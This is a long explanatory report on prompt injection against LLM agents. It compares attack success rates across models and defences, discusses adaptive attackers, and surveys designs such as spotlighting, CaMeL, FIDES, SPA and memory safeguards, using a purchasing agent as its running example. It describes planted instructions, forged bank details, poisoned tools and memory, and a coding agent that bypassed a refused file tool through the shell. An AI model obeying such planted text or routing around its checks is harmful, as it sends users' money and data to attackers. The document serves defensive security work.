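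*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a larger collection may contain the same attack many times. For example, a developer who trained a model on every successful attack from Dziemian and colleagues' competition would have given it many examples of a single template.

### Marking untrusted text

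Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2024, needs no training. Developers alter outside text in a recognisable way and use the system prompt to tell the model never to follow instructions in text altered that way. The mildest version puts delimiters around the text. A stronger one replaces the spaces between words with a special character, so the mark runs through the whole passage. The strongest version encodes all of the text, which only a capable model can then read accurately.

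Ying and colleagues compared spotlighting with other simple defences on AgentDojo. The table gives results for attacks using the "important message" wording, by far the most successful of the seven wordings they tested.

| Defence | What it does | Attack success rate | Utility without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 45.1% | 85.0% |
| Instructional | Warns the model about manipulation | 46.8% | 82.5% |
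| Sandwich | Repeats the user's task after the data | 17.6% | 90.0% |
| Spotlighting | Marks the outside text | 0.3% | 62.5% |
| DeBERTa | Filters the outside text with a small classifier | 3.6% | 40.0% |

The warning had no effect. Spotlighting stopped nearly all attacks but reduced the agent's utility by about a quarter. The utility figures are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests that the test used around 40 tasks. If so, the agent completed two more tasks with the sandwich defence, which may be chance, and nine fewer with spotlighting.

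Ying and colleagues did not adapt their attacks to the defences. A mark also protects the agent only while the mark is attached to the text, and compaction can remove it, as happened in Fei and colleagues' tests.

### Filters and base rates

A filter is a classifier that reads a document before the agent does and estimates whether it contains an attack. A separate classifier is useful because it checks for attacks without also carrying out a task. Ying and colleagues found that agents could often recognise an injection when asked about it explicitly, but acted on it anyway during a task.

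Its main difficulty is that attacks are rare. Suppose 1 in 10,000 documents is malicious, and a filter catches 99% of malicious documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million documents, 100 are malicious, and the filter flags 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999. The chance that a flagged document is malicious is therefore

P(malicious | flagged) = 99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.98%

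About 99 of every 100 alarms are false, so a reviewer will probably soon start to approve them without looking. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

False alarms also accumulate within a task. If the purchasing agent reads 50 documents for one order and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. This helps explain how the DeBERTa filter could cut utility by more than half. On average, one attack in the same million documents still gets through, probably a kind that the filter is bad at recognising.

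The base rate of malicious text differs between sources. If 1 in 100 emails from unknown senders is malicious, half of the same filter's alarms are correct. A company could therefore set a stricter threshold for strangers' emails than for its own files, but an attacker who gets text into those files would then face the looser threshold.

A detector can block legitimate work if an alarm ends the task, as it did in Ying and colleagues' comparison. In tests that put the attack in the user's input, the detector DataSentinel kept attack success below 4%, but the agent completed almost none of the legitimate tasks. An outsider who can't take control of such an agent can still stop it from working by sending it something obviously hostile. Filters may also be less accurate on new material. In these tests, 82% to 97% of attacks got past DeBERTa, about as many as succeeded with no defence.

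Nor can a filter that looks for instructions catch a data injection, as Choi and colleagues' tests showed.

### What developers report

AI developers publish injection results in system cards, which describe a model's capabilities and risks at release. Anthropic reports the most detail. The table shows its figures for successive versions of its Opus model, with and without the safeguards it adds around the model in its products.

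| Model | Test | What the figure counts | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Browser | Share of attacks, from an attacker with 100 tries per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical screen | At least one success in 200 tries | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Browser | Share of single attempts | 31.5% | 0.5% |

Anthropic produced the figures for Opus 4.5 in late 2025, using its own adaptive attacker. Its original safeguards had lowered the attack success rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%, and newer ones lowered it to 1.4%. VentureBeat reported the results for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and for Opus 4.8 in May. For Opus 5, released in July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios.

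These figures don't form a single trend. Opus 4.8 did much worse without safeguards than Opus 4.5 had, probably because Anthropic had made the attacks harder. Opus 5's zero isn't clearly an advance, because Opus 4.8 also scored zero across 129 environments with safeguards on and extended thinking (longer reasoning before it acts) switched off. But Anthropic does report that Opus 5's largest gains in agentic safety over Opus 4.8 were in resisting injection, including in the browser. If the 129 environments were a random sample of similar situations, a score of zero would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%, at the usual 95% level of confidence.

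A model's overall "injection rate" means little without the task and tools, because the setting matters as much as the model. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when it operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on.

Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection benchmark allows comparisons between companies. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results from the Opus 5 system card, which give the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts:

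| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

On a single attempt, Opus 5's rate was 0.2% and Opus 4.8's was 0.5%. The test came from an outside company, but Anthropic published the comparison, in which its own models did best.

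Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on the external benchmark, though Anthropic ran most of the card's evaluations itself. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. A supplier could exploit this weakness by writing "your finance director has approved this", and an injection test might not reveal it.

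Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) claims that Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, resists injection better than Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model makes the slightly weaker claim that it performed similarly or better on every injection test. The card also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

OpenAI reports a robustness score, the share of attacks that fail. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, gives OpenAI's October scores for GPT-6 Sol as 99.99% for direct attacks and 97.13% for indirect ones. About 1 in 35 indirect attacks therefore succeeded, compared with 1 in 10,000 direct attacks. These figures aren't comparable with Gray Swan's, because a robustness score alone doesn't show how often the attacker could retry or whether the attacks were new. For the earlier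 GPT-5.5, VentureBeat found that OpenAI had tested only known attacks on connectors, which link a model to services such as email.

Gray Swan has since begun publishing its own results for many companies' models in a Frontier Hazard Tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with 2.3% and 2.5% of attackers succeeding within 15 attacks, and that Anthropic's models were close behind. Against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 94.3% succeeded. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a figure of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Gray Swan says it pays for the public evaluations itself and controls what it publishes. It also works with developers, including Nvidia, with which it built 12 of the tracker's tests.

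### What retries do

An attack success rate that is low on the first attempt can rise sharply with repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for that model as 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If the attempts were independent, the rates would be 38% after ten and over 99% after 100. The actual rates are lower because some situations are easy to attack and others very hard, so additional attempts mostly repeat earlier failures.

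This is good for the defender, but it also makes extrapolation unsafe in either direction. We can't infer the success rate within 200 attempts from a 2.0% rate within 15. For Opus 4.6 on a graphical screen, 200 attempts raised the rate from 17.8% to 78.6%, and even with safeguards, more than half of the attacks eventually succeeded.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

All the tests with a fixed set of attacks give the defender an unrealistic advantage. Researchers publish the attacks, developers build defences that stop them, and those defences are then tested against the same attacks.

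*The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get around a model's safety rules), using attacks designed for each defence. The defences included spotlighting, the sandwich defence, StruQ, a later version of SecAlign and several filters. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Automated search, reinforcement learning and human attackers got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Ye and colleagues cite the study as finding that human attackers routinely reach 100% success against models with near-perfect benchmark scores.

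The difference follows from what each test measures. Let s(a) be the probability that an attack text a gets past a defence. A benchmark with n fixed attacks reports the average

(s(a₁) + s(a₂) + … + s(aₙ)) / n

but an adaptive attacker looks for the largest s(a) among all the texts they could write. Suppose a defence always stops 999 of 1,000 known wordings, and the last one works 90% of the time. The benchmark reports a success rate of 0.09%. An attacker who finds that wording succeeds 90% of the time and can use it again. Training on the 1,000 wordings could lower the average further without making any difference to a wording that nobody has collected.

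The attackers in the study had advantages that a dishonest supplier might lack. They could try many versions, see how the system responded and, for some attacks, examine the model's internals. But a supplier who subscribes to the same purchasing agent can practise on a private copy. The twelve defences were mostly research prototypes on models now at least a year old, so the 90% figure doesn't apply to a late-2026 product with several defences. The warning about how to read a score near zero still holds.

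Later work adds support for that warning. Kurakin and colleagues, for example, successfully attacked two 2026 models that had perfect scores on fixed attacks. The security company PromptArmor says in *FrontierBreach* that its benchmark of long office tasks produces successful attacks on frontier models from every provider. It also calls the benchmark the only known one with any success against Gemini 4 Carbon, which is hard to reconcile with the 2.5% attack success rate on Gray Swan's tracker. Gray Swan's co-founder, Zico Kolter, warns that attackers now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions, according to iAfrica. A model trained on last year's short commands may have no defence against these passages.

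### Can training make a model reliable?

David C argues, in work published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that the way models work may prevent anyone from ever fully mitigating prompt injection. Developers point to falling attack success rates. Both can be right. Anthropic has called prompt injection "far from a solved problem", and The Decoder reports that OpenAI said in December 2025 that it may never be solved. Several of Nasr's co-authors worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

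The argument from architecture supports the claim that nobody can guarantee a model of the current type will reject every planted instruction, whereas a database with parameterised queries does reject every injected command. The adaptive attacks are consistent with this claim but don't prove it, since the failure of twelve defences doesn't show that every defence must fail. The lack of a guarantee also doesn't set a lower limit on the attacks' success rate, which could keep falling for years without reaching zero.

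The developers' figures are good evidence that the newest models resist the tested attacks far better than their predecessors. The improvement appears in an outside company's test as well as in Anthropic's own, and models from two competing developers now have similar scores. This makes it less likely that the improvement reflects one company's choice of a flattering benchmark. But the figures mostly come from tests of planted instructions with a limited number of attempts. They provide little evidence about forged records, which in Choi and colleagues' tests fooled GPT-5.2 far more often than planted instructions did.

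The practical disagreement is about how much power to give an agent, given these numbers. Suppose an attacker sends 15 emails to each of 10,000 companies that use the purchasing agent, and 2.0% of the agents eventually pay a €2,000 deposit to the wrong account. The attacker makes 200 × €2,000 = €400,000. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 20.0%, the attacker would make €4 million, so better training would have prevented nine-tenths of the loss. A 2.0% failure rate might be acceptable if the agent only summarised quotes, because a person would still check the account number before paying. An agent that pays by itself needs some other check on where the money goes.

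## Keeping untrusted text away from the agent's decisions

A developer who can't rely on the model to ignore a hostile email can still limit what the email can change. The designs in this section assume that planted text will sometimes fool the model, so most of them put ordinary software between the text and the agent's actions.

An email can interfere with a purchase through the control flow (which actions the agent takes, and in what order) or the data flow (which values go into those actions). A design can protect one flow without protecting the other. If Birch's quote causes the purchasing agent to forward Alder's prices, it changes the control flow by adding an action. A forged message with a thief's account number is a data injection and changes only the data flow.

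### Fixing the plan before reading anything

The simplest way to protect the control flow is to have the agent choose its actions before it reads any outside text. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) call this plan-then-execute in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. The model plans two tool calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the boss, and the software carries them out. A hostile calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient, but it can rewrite the body of the email.

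The purchasing agent would plan to search the mailbox for quotes, extract the price and account number from each, and pay €2,000 to the supplier with the lowest price. Birch's hidden request to forward the other quotes now has no effect, because the plan doesn't include forwarding anything. But the forged bank details work as well as before, because the plan can't specify the account number in advance, so whoever wrote the email supplies it.

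### A planner that never sees the emails

Ordinary software can't reliably find the price in a freely worded email, so a model has to read it. If the planning model reads it, the email is back in the planner's context. In 2023, Willison proposed avoiding this with the dual-model pattern, in which one model plans and can use tools but never sees outside text, while a second, quarantined model reads that text and has no tools.

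The planner handles the results without seeing them. It might call the quarantined model to find the account number in Alder's email, and the software stores the result under a name such as $ACCOUNT. The planner puts that name in the payment call, and the software substitutes the actual number when the payment tool runs. If the email contains an instruction to forward every quote, the quarantined model may follow it, but that model can only produce text, and the instruction never reaches the planner, which chooses the actions.

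Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns that separate outside text from an agent's actions to different degrees:

| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through tool results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading outside text | The values in those calls |
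| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer | The answer about that document |
| Dual model | The planner refers to outside text only by name | The text behind the name |
| Code-then-execute | The planner writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | The values the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt once the model has acted on it | The action taken before the removal |

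The last pattern is for hostile text in the user's own prompt, which may have arrived there by copy and paste.

Map-reduce works well for comparing quotes. A model reads each quote separately and may return only a number, and ordinary code then picks the lowest. Birch can still lie about its own price, as it could in any quote, but its text can't change the figure for Alder.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable safety guarantees. They recommend narrower agents, in which text from outsiders can't trigger any consequential action. This would prevent such text from adding a step to the purchasing agent's task. But the user wants the agent to make the payment, so the developer still needs a way to check the account number.

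### Labels that follow the account number

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, combines the dual-model pattern with provenance labels, machine-kept records of where each value came from. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, CaMeL works as follows:

1. The planner turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
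3. When the program needs information from outside text, the interpreter calls the quarantined model and stores its answer as a variable.
4. The interpreter labels each variable with its sources and with the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in code examines the call, its inputs and their labels, and allows or denies it.

For the purchasing agent, the program might look like this, where "read" calls the quarantined model:

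```
quotes = search_mailbox("supplier quotes")
offers = [read(q, "supplier, price, account") for q in quotes]
best   = lowest_price(offers)
pay(best.account, 2000)
```

Everything the quarantined model extracts from a quote keeps the label "email from a third party". *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of such agents, includes a run in which an isolated model takes a recipient's address from an untrusted email, and the address stays untrusted.

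Suppose the developer writes a payment rule that accepts an account number only if it came from the user or the company's supplier file. The amount must come from the user, but a supplier can provide the payment reference.

| Input to the payment tool | Label | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Amount, €2,000 | User | Accepted |
| Payment reference | Email from a third party | Accepted |
| Account number | Email from a third party | Rejected, so the payment stops |

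The rule stops the payment to the thief, but it would also stop a payment to Alder's real account if that number had come by email.

The rule may still reject the account number if the program takes only the supplier's name from the email and looks up the account in the company's file. The emails determined which supplier was cheapest, so they also influenced which account number the program looked up. If labels follow that influence, the number from the file counts as partly dependent on an email, and the rule rejects it.

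The developer therefore has to write an exception. A reasonable one would accept a lookup result if the program could choose only among suppliers already in the file. A hostile email could then cause the deposit to go to the wrong approved supplier, but not to anyone outside the file.

Some manipulation would still succeed. Birch could quote a price it doesn't intend to honour, win the comparison and receive €2,000 in its genuine account. An email could also slant the summary the user reads. If the user copies the thief's account number into the request, the system labels the number as the user's and the payment goes ahead.

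### What the labels guarantee

Labels can also keep information from leaking. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), which gives machine-checked definitions of security for agents, describes a dual-model agent that reads an email and sends a reply. Planted text makes the quarantined model quote private notes in the reply, and the agent sends it as planned. When the same plan runs with CaMeL's labels, the software blocks the reply.

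Microsoft's FIDES, presented by Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists the permitted readers. If the agent derives z from x and y, their labels combine:

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

For integrity, the operation ⊔ makes the result untrusted if either input is untrusted. For confidentiality, it keeps only the readers the two inputs share. If the user and Alder may read Alder's quote, and the user and Birch may read Birch's, only the user may read a comparison of the two. A rule based on this label would stop the agent from sending that comparison to Birch.

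FIDES also labels the planner's context. When a tool returns data less trusted than the context, the software hides the data in a variable. The planner can read the variable, but its context then becomes untrusted, and the software blocks any later action that requires a trusted context.

The resulting guarantee is that a tool call either satisfies the policy or doesn't run, even if planted text has completely fooled the model. For confidentiality, Costa and colleagues state a property called explicit secrecy. Let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of the agent's data that differ only in their secrets, and let g be the effect of one particular sequence of actions. Then

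d₁ =_L d₂ ⇒ g(d₁) =_L g(d₂)

where =_L means that an outsider can't see any difference. If the data looked the same to an outsider beforehand, it still looks the same after those actions.

The property compares the same actions on different data, so it doesn't cover what an outsider can learn from the agent's choice of actions. Suppose the agent asks Birch for a discount only if Alder is cheaper. The message contains no secret, but Birch can learn something about Alder's price from receiving it. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because preventing it would essentially forbid publicly visible actions once the agent had read anything secret.

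*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* gives a starker example, in which a plan sends the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both numbers are constants in the plan, so labels that follow only data don't stop the plan from sending them. Even a refused call can leak information if the attacker sees its inputs, though seeing only the name of the refused tool is harmless.

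All these guarantees rest on assumptions. Costa and colleagues assume that the user, the system prompt, the planning model and the tool descriptions can be trusted. Their guarantee therefore doesn't cover a poisoned tool description like the kind Invariant Labs demonstrated, or an accidental misreading of the user's request. The guarantees also depend on someone assigning the right labels and writing the right rules.

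The rules must also cover every way of performing an action. Li and colleagues, who compared agents with operating systems, found that a coding agent could still write to a file with a shell command when its file tool refused to. Similarly, a payment rule would achieve little if the purchasing agent could also log in to the bank's website.

### How FIDES was tested

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its rules on. With the rules off, 21 attacks succeeded because the planner could still open hidden text and then continue.

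This is good evidence that the software enforces its rules, but the test was favourable to it. AgentDojo has no provenance labels, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. Someone protecting a real mailbox wouldn't know in advance where attacks would appear. The researchers also didn't count attacks that only changed what the agent told its user, such as one that made it praise a travel destination. An attack that made the purchasing agent praise Birch wouldn't be counted either.

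The payment rule was also weaker than the one in the running example. It required the agent to decide on the payment in a trusted context but didn't check the labels on the inputs, so a planner that passed the thief's account number inside a variable would have satisfied it. Costa and colleagues explain how to require a trusted recipient, so FIDES can enforce the stricter rule. But the zero in their results doesn't show that FIDES stopped forged bank details.

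### The cost in completed tasks

The table compares utility on AgentDojo without attacks. The FIDES figures are simple averages of the four environments.

| Design | Model | Comparison agent | With label rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent with labels | o1 | 84.0% | 44.4% |
| FIDES | GPT-4o | 84.3% | 50.0% |
| FIDES | o1 | 84.0% | 60.8% |
| CaMeL, strict, in Choi and colleagues' test | GPT-5.2 | 86.5% | 36.5% |
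| SPA, Girrens and Wang's design | GPT-5.4 nano | 53.0% | 29.0% |

The comparison agent is an ordinary one with no defense in the first four rows, and SPA with the label rules switched off in the last. The models and rules also differ between rows, so the table can't be used to rank the designs.

The FIDES results suggest that as models improve, hiding text in variables will reduce task completion less, but enforcing the rules will still reduce it. With GPT-4o, hiding text lowered task completion by about 24 percentage points, often because the model mixed up the variables or didn't use the quarantined model when it should have. Enforcing the rules lowered it by another 11. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, hiding text lowered task completion by only 6 points, but the rules lowered it by 17. Even a better model can't complete a task that the rules forbid. Many of the forbidden tasks were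 in banking, where the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

SPA gives some idea of how often stricter rules would stop an agent. It checks the label on every input to a tool call, and those checks stopped about 53% of runs. They prevented very few attacks on AgentDojo, where only 4 of 949 succeeded with the label rules off and none did with them on. But AgentDojo's attacks are mostly planted instructions, which a plan fixed in advance already stops. Labels on inputs are meant to catch planted values, and CaMeL without its label policies let a quarter of those through in Choi and colleagues' tests.

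The designs also take more time and tokens, because each question to a quarantined model requires another call. Costa and colleagues did not optimise FIDES for speed.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that comparisons like these are unfair to label rules. In practice, many agents have to ask their users before they take a consequential action, whereas the undefended agent in a benchmark takes it unasked. They therefore measure how many tasks an agent completes with at most k human approvals:

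TCR@k = (tasks completed with k or fewer approvals) / (all tasks)

On AgentDojo with o3-mini, an ordinary agent that asked for approval before every consequential action completed 24.3% of tasks without needing any approvals. That share was 35.5% for an ordinary agent with labels, 50.1% for FIDES, and 59.1% for PRUDENTIA, the design introduced in the paper that reports these results. PRUDENTIA builds on FIDES and gives the planner the rules in advance.

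On this measure, label rules make the agent more useful because it can act alone whenever the labels show that an action is safe. The comparison is fair for an agent that would otherwise ask before every payment, but a company that already lets its agent pay without asking would find the agent less useful under these rules.

### When the next step depends on the text

If an agent can plan every step without reading outside text, protecting it may barely affect its performance. Kolluri and colleagues also tested PRUDENTIA on WASP, a benchmark in which an agent uses simulated versions of Reddit and the programming site GitLab. Attacks diverted an ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and site, but never diverted PRUDENTIA. PRUDENTIA completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent, in about as many steps. The tasks were to post a comment or upvote a post, so the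 planner didn't need to read what strangers had written.

If the user tells the purchasing agent to "do whatever Alder's onboarding email asks", no plan written in advance can include the right steps. Costa and colleagues call a task data dependent if no single sequence of actions would complete it whatever the data contains. They classify about a fifth of AgentDojo's tasks as data dependent, including more than 40% of those in banking and Slack.

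CaMeL's plan can't change in response to what the tools return, but FIDES can let its planner see a restricted answer. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, the agent has to create a calendar event if an email asks for a meeting. The quarantined model may answer only yes or no. If the answer is yes, the planner has the quarantined model extract the details into a variable for the calendar tool. A policy can let the planner see the answer because one bit is too little to carry an instruction.

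The purchasing agent could sort its mail the same way, with "quote", "invoice", "change of bank details" and "other" as the only permitted answers. An attacker could still get an email put in the wrong category but couldn't add a new one. Even a wrong yes-or-no answer can cost the user a lot of money. If the user wants an invoice paid only once the goods have shipped, a dishonest supplier just needs to get the quarantined model to answer yes. The researchers' AgentDojo tests didn't include restricted answers, so they don't show how well the method works.

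Onboarding instructions won't fit into four categories, so the planner may have to read the email itself. In PRUDENTIA, the planner can first ask the user to vouch for the text. If the email lists ten tasks, the user vouches once and the agent carries out all ten. Otherwise, the user would have to approve each consequential task separately. With o4-mini on AgentDojo, PRUDENTIA needed about half as many human interventions as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8 over all completed tasks) but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

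These tests contained no attacks and assumed that people would approve every request. Vouching for an email makes all of it trusted, so a user who overlooked an eleventh task in it would have authorised that task too.

### SPA and later requests

A plan fixed in advance protects one request, but a later request may need the results of the first. In Girrens and Wang's example, a user asks an agent on Monday to find an invoice and keep the details. On Tuesday, the user asks it to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". If the agent shows Monday's invoice to Tuesday's planner, any instruction hidden in it could influence the new plan, but if the agent hides all its stored results, it can't tell which invoice the user means.

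SPA gives the planner a description of each stored result but not its contents. The description includes the result's format, what it represents and which request produced it. Monday's planner wrote most of the description before any tool ran, so the invoice's author couldn't add anything to it. Tuesday's planner can then write a plan that retrieves the invoice and pays it. When the software retrieves the account number, it also restores the number's original label, so the payment rule treats the number as it would have on Monday.

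The plan can contain only six kinds of step: retrieving a stored result, calling a tool, querying the quarantined model, showing something to the user, branching and looping. SPA checks the labels throughout the plan before taking any action. The check includes branches, so an action inside "if the email says the goods have shipped" inherits the email's label even if the email supplies none of the action's inputs. Labels on data alone would miss this case. If a plan fails the check, SPA abandons the request and doesn't let the planner try again, since repeated attempts could eventually produce an unsafe plan that passes.

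Girrens and Wang tested this on a version of AgentDojo that divides each task into several requests. When an earlier result was available, later plans retrieved it 95.4% of the time without label rules and 89.9% with them. Hiding the stored values from the planner and giving it only descriptions reduced utility slightly, from 65.9% to 62.5%. The label rules again caused the largest drop, from 62.5% to 35.3%.

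With the rules on, attacks succeeded in 0.2% of runs, though SPA had rejected the plan in two of those runs. The researchers caution that the attacks weren't designed to lie dormant between requests, so the result is only weak evidence about memory poisoning.

SPA can also hide tool descriptions from the planner, which would protect it from the poisoned descriptions that FIDES has to trust. The system infers which tools it needs from the user's request, and software later matches them with the installed ones. The matching failed in about three-quarters of runs, and utility on the original AgentDojo fell to 14.1%, or 6.7% with label rules. The method isn't practical in this form, though both figures come from a small model.

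### Isolating raw tool output

Some designs from 2026 keep more of the ordinary agent loop and isolate only the raw tool output. In *AgentSys* (2026), before calling a tool, the main agent specifies the format of the answer it needs. A short-lived worker agent reads the output and returns an answer in that format, and software checks the format before adding the answer to the main context. The worker doesn't get the conversation, the main agent's memory or the user's request. Because the raw output stays out of the main context, a planted instruction can't remain there and influence every later step, and long outputs don't fill the context window.

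If a sub-agent reports the price in a form with only a numeric field, instead of in free text, there is no room for Birch's advertising or a hidden instruction. Adding a field for general remarks weakens this protection. A correct format also doesn't guarantee that a value is safe to use, since a correctly formatted account number may still belong to a thief.

Work that passes between several agents needs similar protection. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to teams of agents and provides a multi-agent version of AgentDojo for testing them.

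*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) describes a looser check for long texts such as emails. Software gives the text to a model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, the software rejects the text or has the model remove the part that caused the call. Otherwise, the text goes to the agent. This can catch an instruction that causes an immediate tool call, but it would miss a false account number, which wouldn't cause one.

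In AgentVisor, a system by Ying and colleagues, the main agent reads everything and a second model audits its actions. The auditing model receives the user's request, the proposed tool call and a short structured record of earlier steps, but no raw outside text. It checks whether the action fits the request and whether inputs such as recipients match what the user specified. If either check fails, it explains the problem and the main agent gets one chance to revise the call.

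AgentVisor reduced attack success to 0.65% and lowered utility by 1.45% on average, far less than the label rules did. But it relies on a model's judgement and can't guarantee that a forbidden action won't run. The revised call also runs without a second audit. The purchasing agent's user gave an amount but no account number, so the auditor could catch a wrong amount, such as €6,000, more easily than a €2,000 deposit to a thief's account.

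## Designing a context pipeline stage by stage

A company that finds strict label rules too burdensome can keep the ordinary agent loop and add smaller checks along the context pipeline. These checks should still work when the model has followed a hostile instruction or treated a forged record as genuine. For the purchasing agent, the first decision is what it may read.

### What may enter

Anthropic advises developers to look for "the smallest possible set of high-signal tokens" that produces the result they want. The advice is meant to keep the model accurate, but following it also reduces exposure to attacks. Suppose 1 in 1,000 emails contains planted text, independently of the others. An agent that reads 50 emails has a 4.9% chance of reading planted text, and an agent that reads five has a 0.5% chance. The purchasing agent's search should return the three quotes, not every message that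 mentions parts.

A small context gives less protection against someone who makes their text relevant to the task. The agent has to read Birch's quote to do its job, and fewer other documents are in the window to contradict it.

The same reasoning applies to tools. Anthropic warns against large sets of overlapping tools because the agent struggles to choose between them. Every third-party tool also adds a description that an outsider wrote. Deng and colleagues cite an audit that found security vulnerabilities in about 26% of community-contributed skills. Removing the quote comparison tool would make the agent simpler and safer, but it would lose whatever that tool did better than the built-in ones.

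Fetching documents on demand is good context engineering, but it creates a security risk. In the approach Anthropic describes, the agent keeps file paths, links and saved queries, and loads the contents only when it needs them. This keeps the context window small, and it also lets text the agent has already read influence what it reads next. Birch's email could link to a "current price list" that contains the real attack. Outsiders may also have chosen the file names that agents use as hints about what to open.

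A compromise is to let the agent search the mailbox and the company's documents freely but not follow links in emails. It would then need the user's permission to read a delivery schedule on Alder's website.

### Recording the source

Before the model reads a quote, the pipeline should copy the sender's address and the message number from the mail service into a record the model can't edit. This addresses forged senders and claims that lose their origin when the agent rewrites them. The memory tests of provenance labels support this. The main drawback is that label rules also block legitimate work.

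Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a stricter use of source records for an internal coding agent. Software checks who wrote each piece of data and filters out data from untrustworthy sources before it reaches the context window, and people review anything the software wrongly blocks. A filter that strict wouldn't work for the purchasing agent, because outsiders write all the quotes.

Knowing who sent a message also doesn't establish what the sender is allowed to decide. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes a similar point about credentials, which can give access to a system without showing which actions are authorised. A genuine email from Alder is good evidence of Alder's price, but Alder has no authority to raise the user's spending limit.

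### How much to keep

Once the agent has taken the prices from the quotes, it rarely needs the full emails again. Anthropic considers clearing old tool results one of the safest and lightest forms of compaction. Clearing them also removes any planted text before it can influence more steps.

But clearing text from the context can't undo its earlier influence. If the agent has already concluded that Alder changed banks, deleting the email removes the evidence but doesn't change that conclusion. The pipeline should keep a pointer to the original message beside each value the agent extracts, so that software or a person can check it later. Clearing also means that the agent has to fetch the email again if it needs another detail, which takes time and exposes it to the planted text again.

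Developers also need to check what survives compaction. Claude Code, for example, continues with a summary and the five files it accessed most recently. This helps it resume work, but a hostile file opened just before compaction could be carried over in full. Anthropic recommends first tuning the summarising prompt to capture everything relevant, and then trimming the excess. Developers who do this should test whether summaries keep the user's restrictions as well as the facts of the task, since Salle and colleagues found that summaries lose restrictions far more often than instructions about what to build.

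Reusing a summary saves tokens but also repeats any mistakes in it. If the company loads the same summary of Birch for every purchase, one poisoned email can affect them all. The *AI Agent Security Cheat Sheet*, a list of practices from OWASP, suggests considering a separate model call to validate or summarise untrusted content. If that call produces a free-text summary, it could still repeat Birch's advertising in a neutral voice. A form with fixed fields makes that less likely but loses details that don't fit.

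### Who may write to memory, and for how long

OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes MemoryTrap, a flaw Cisco researchers found in Claude Code. After a programmer copied a project, the agent suggested installing the packages the project needed. Once the programmer agreed, hostile content reached the agent's stored memory and global settings, and influenced the system prompt. That content could then affect other projects, even after a restart. Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50, which closed the particular route Cisco had reported.

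The case suggests that the purchasing agent's software should load notes with no more authority than the text they came from, and that only one program should be able to write them. An installer or stray script that can edit the memory file directly can bypass any check on what the agent saves.

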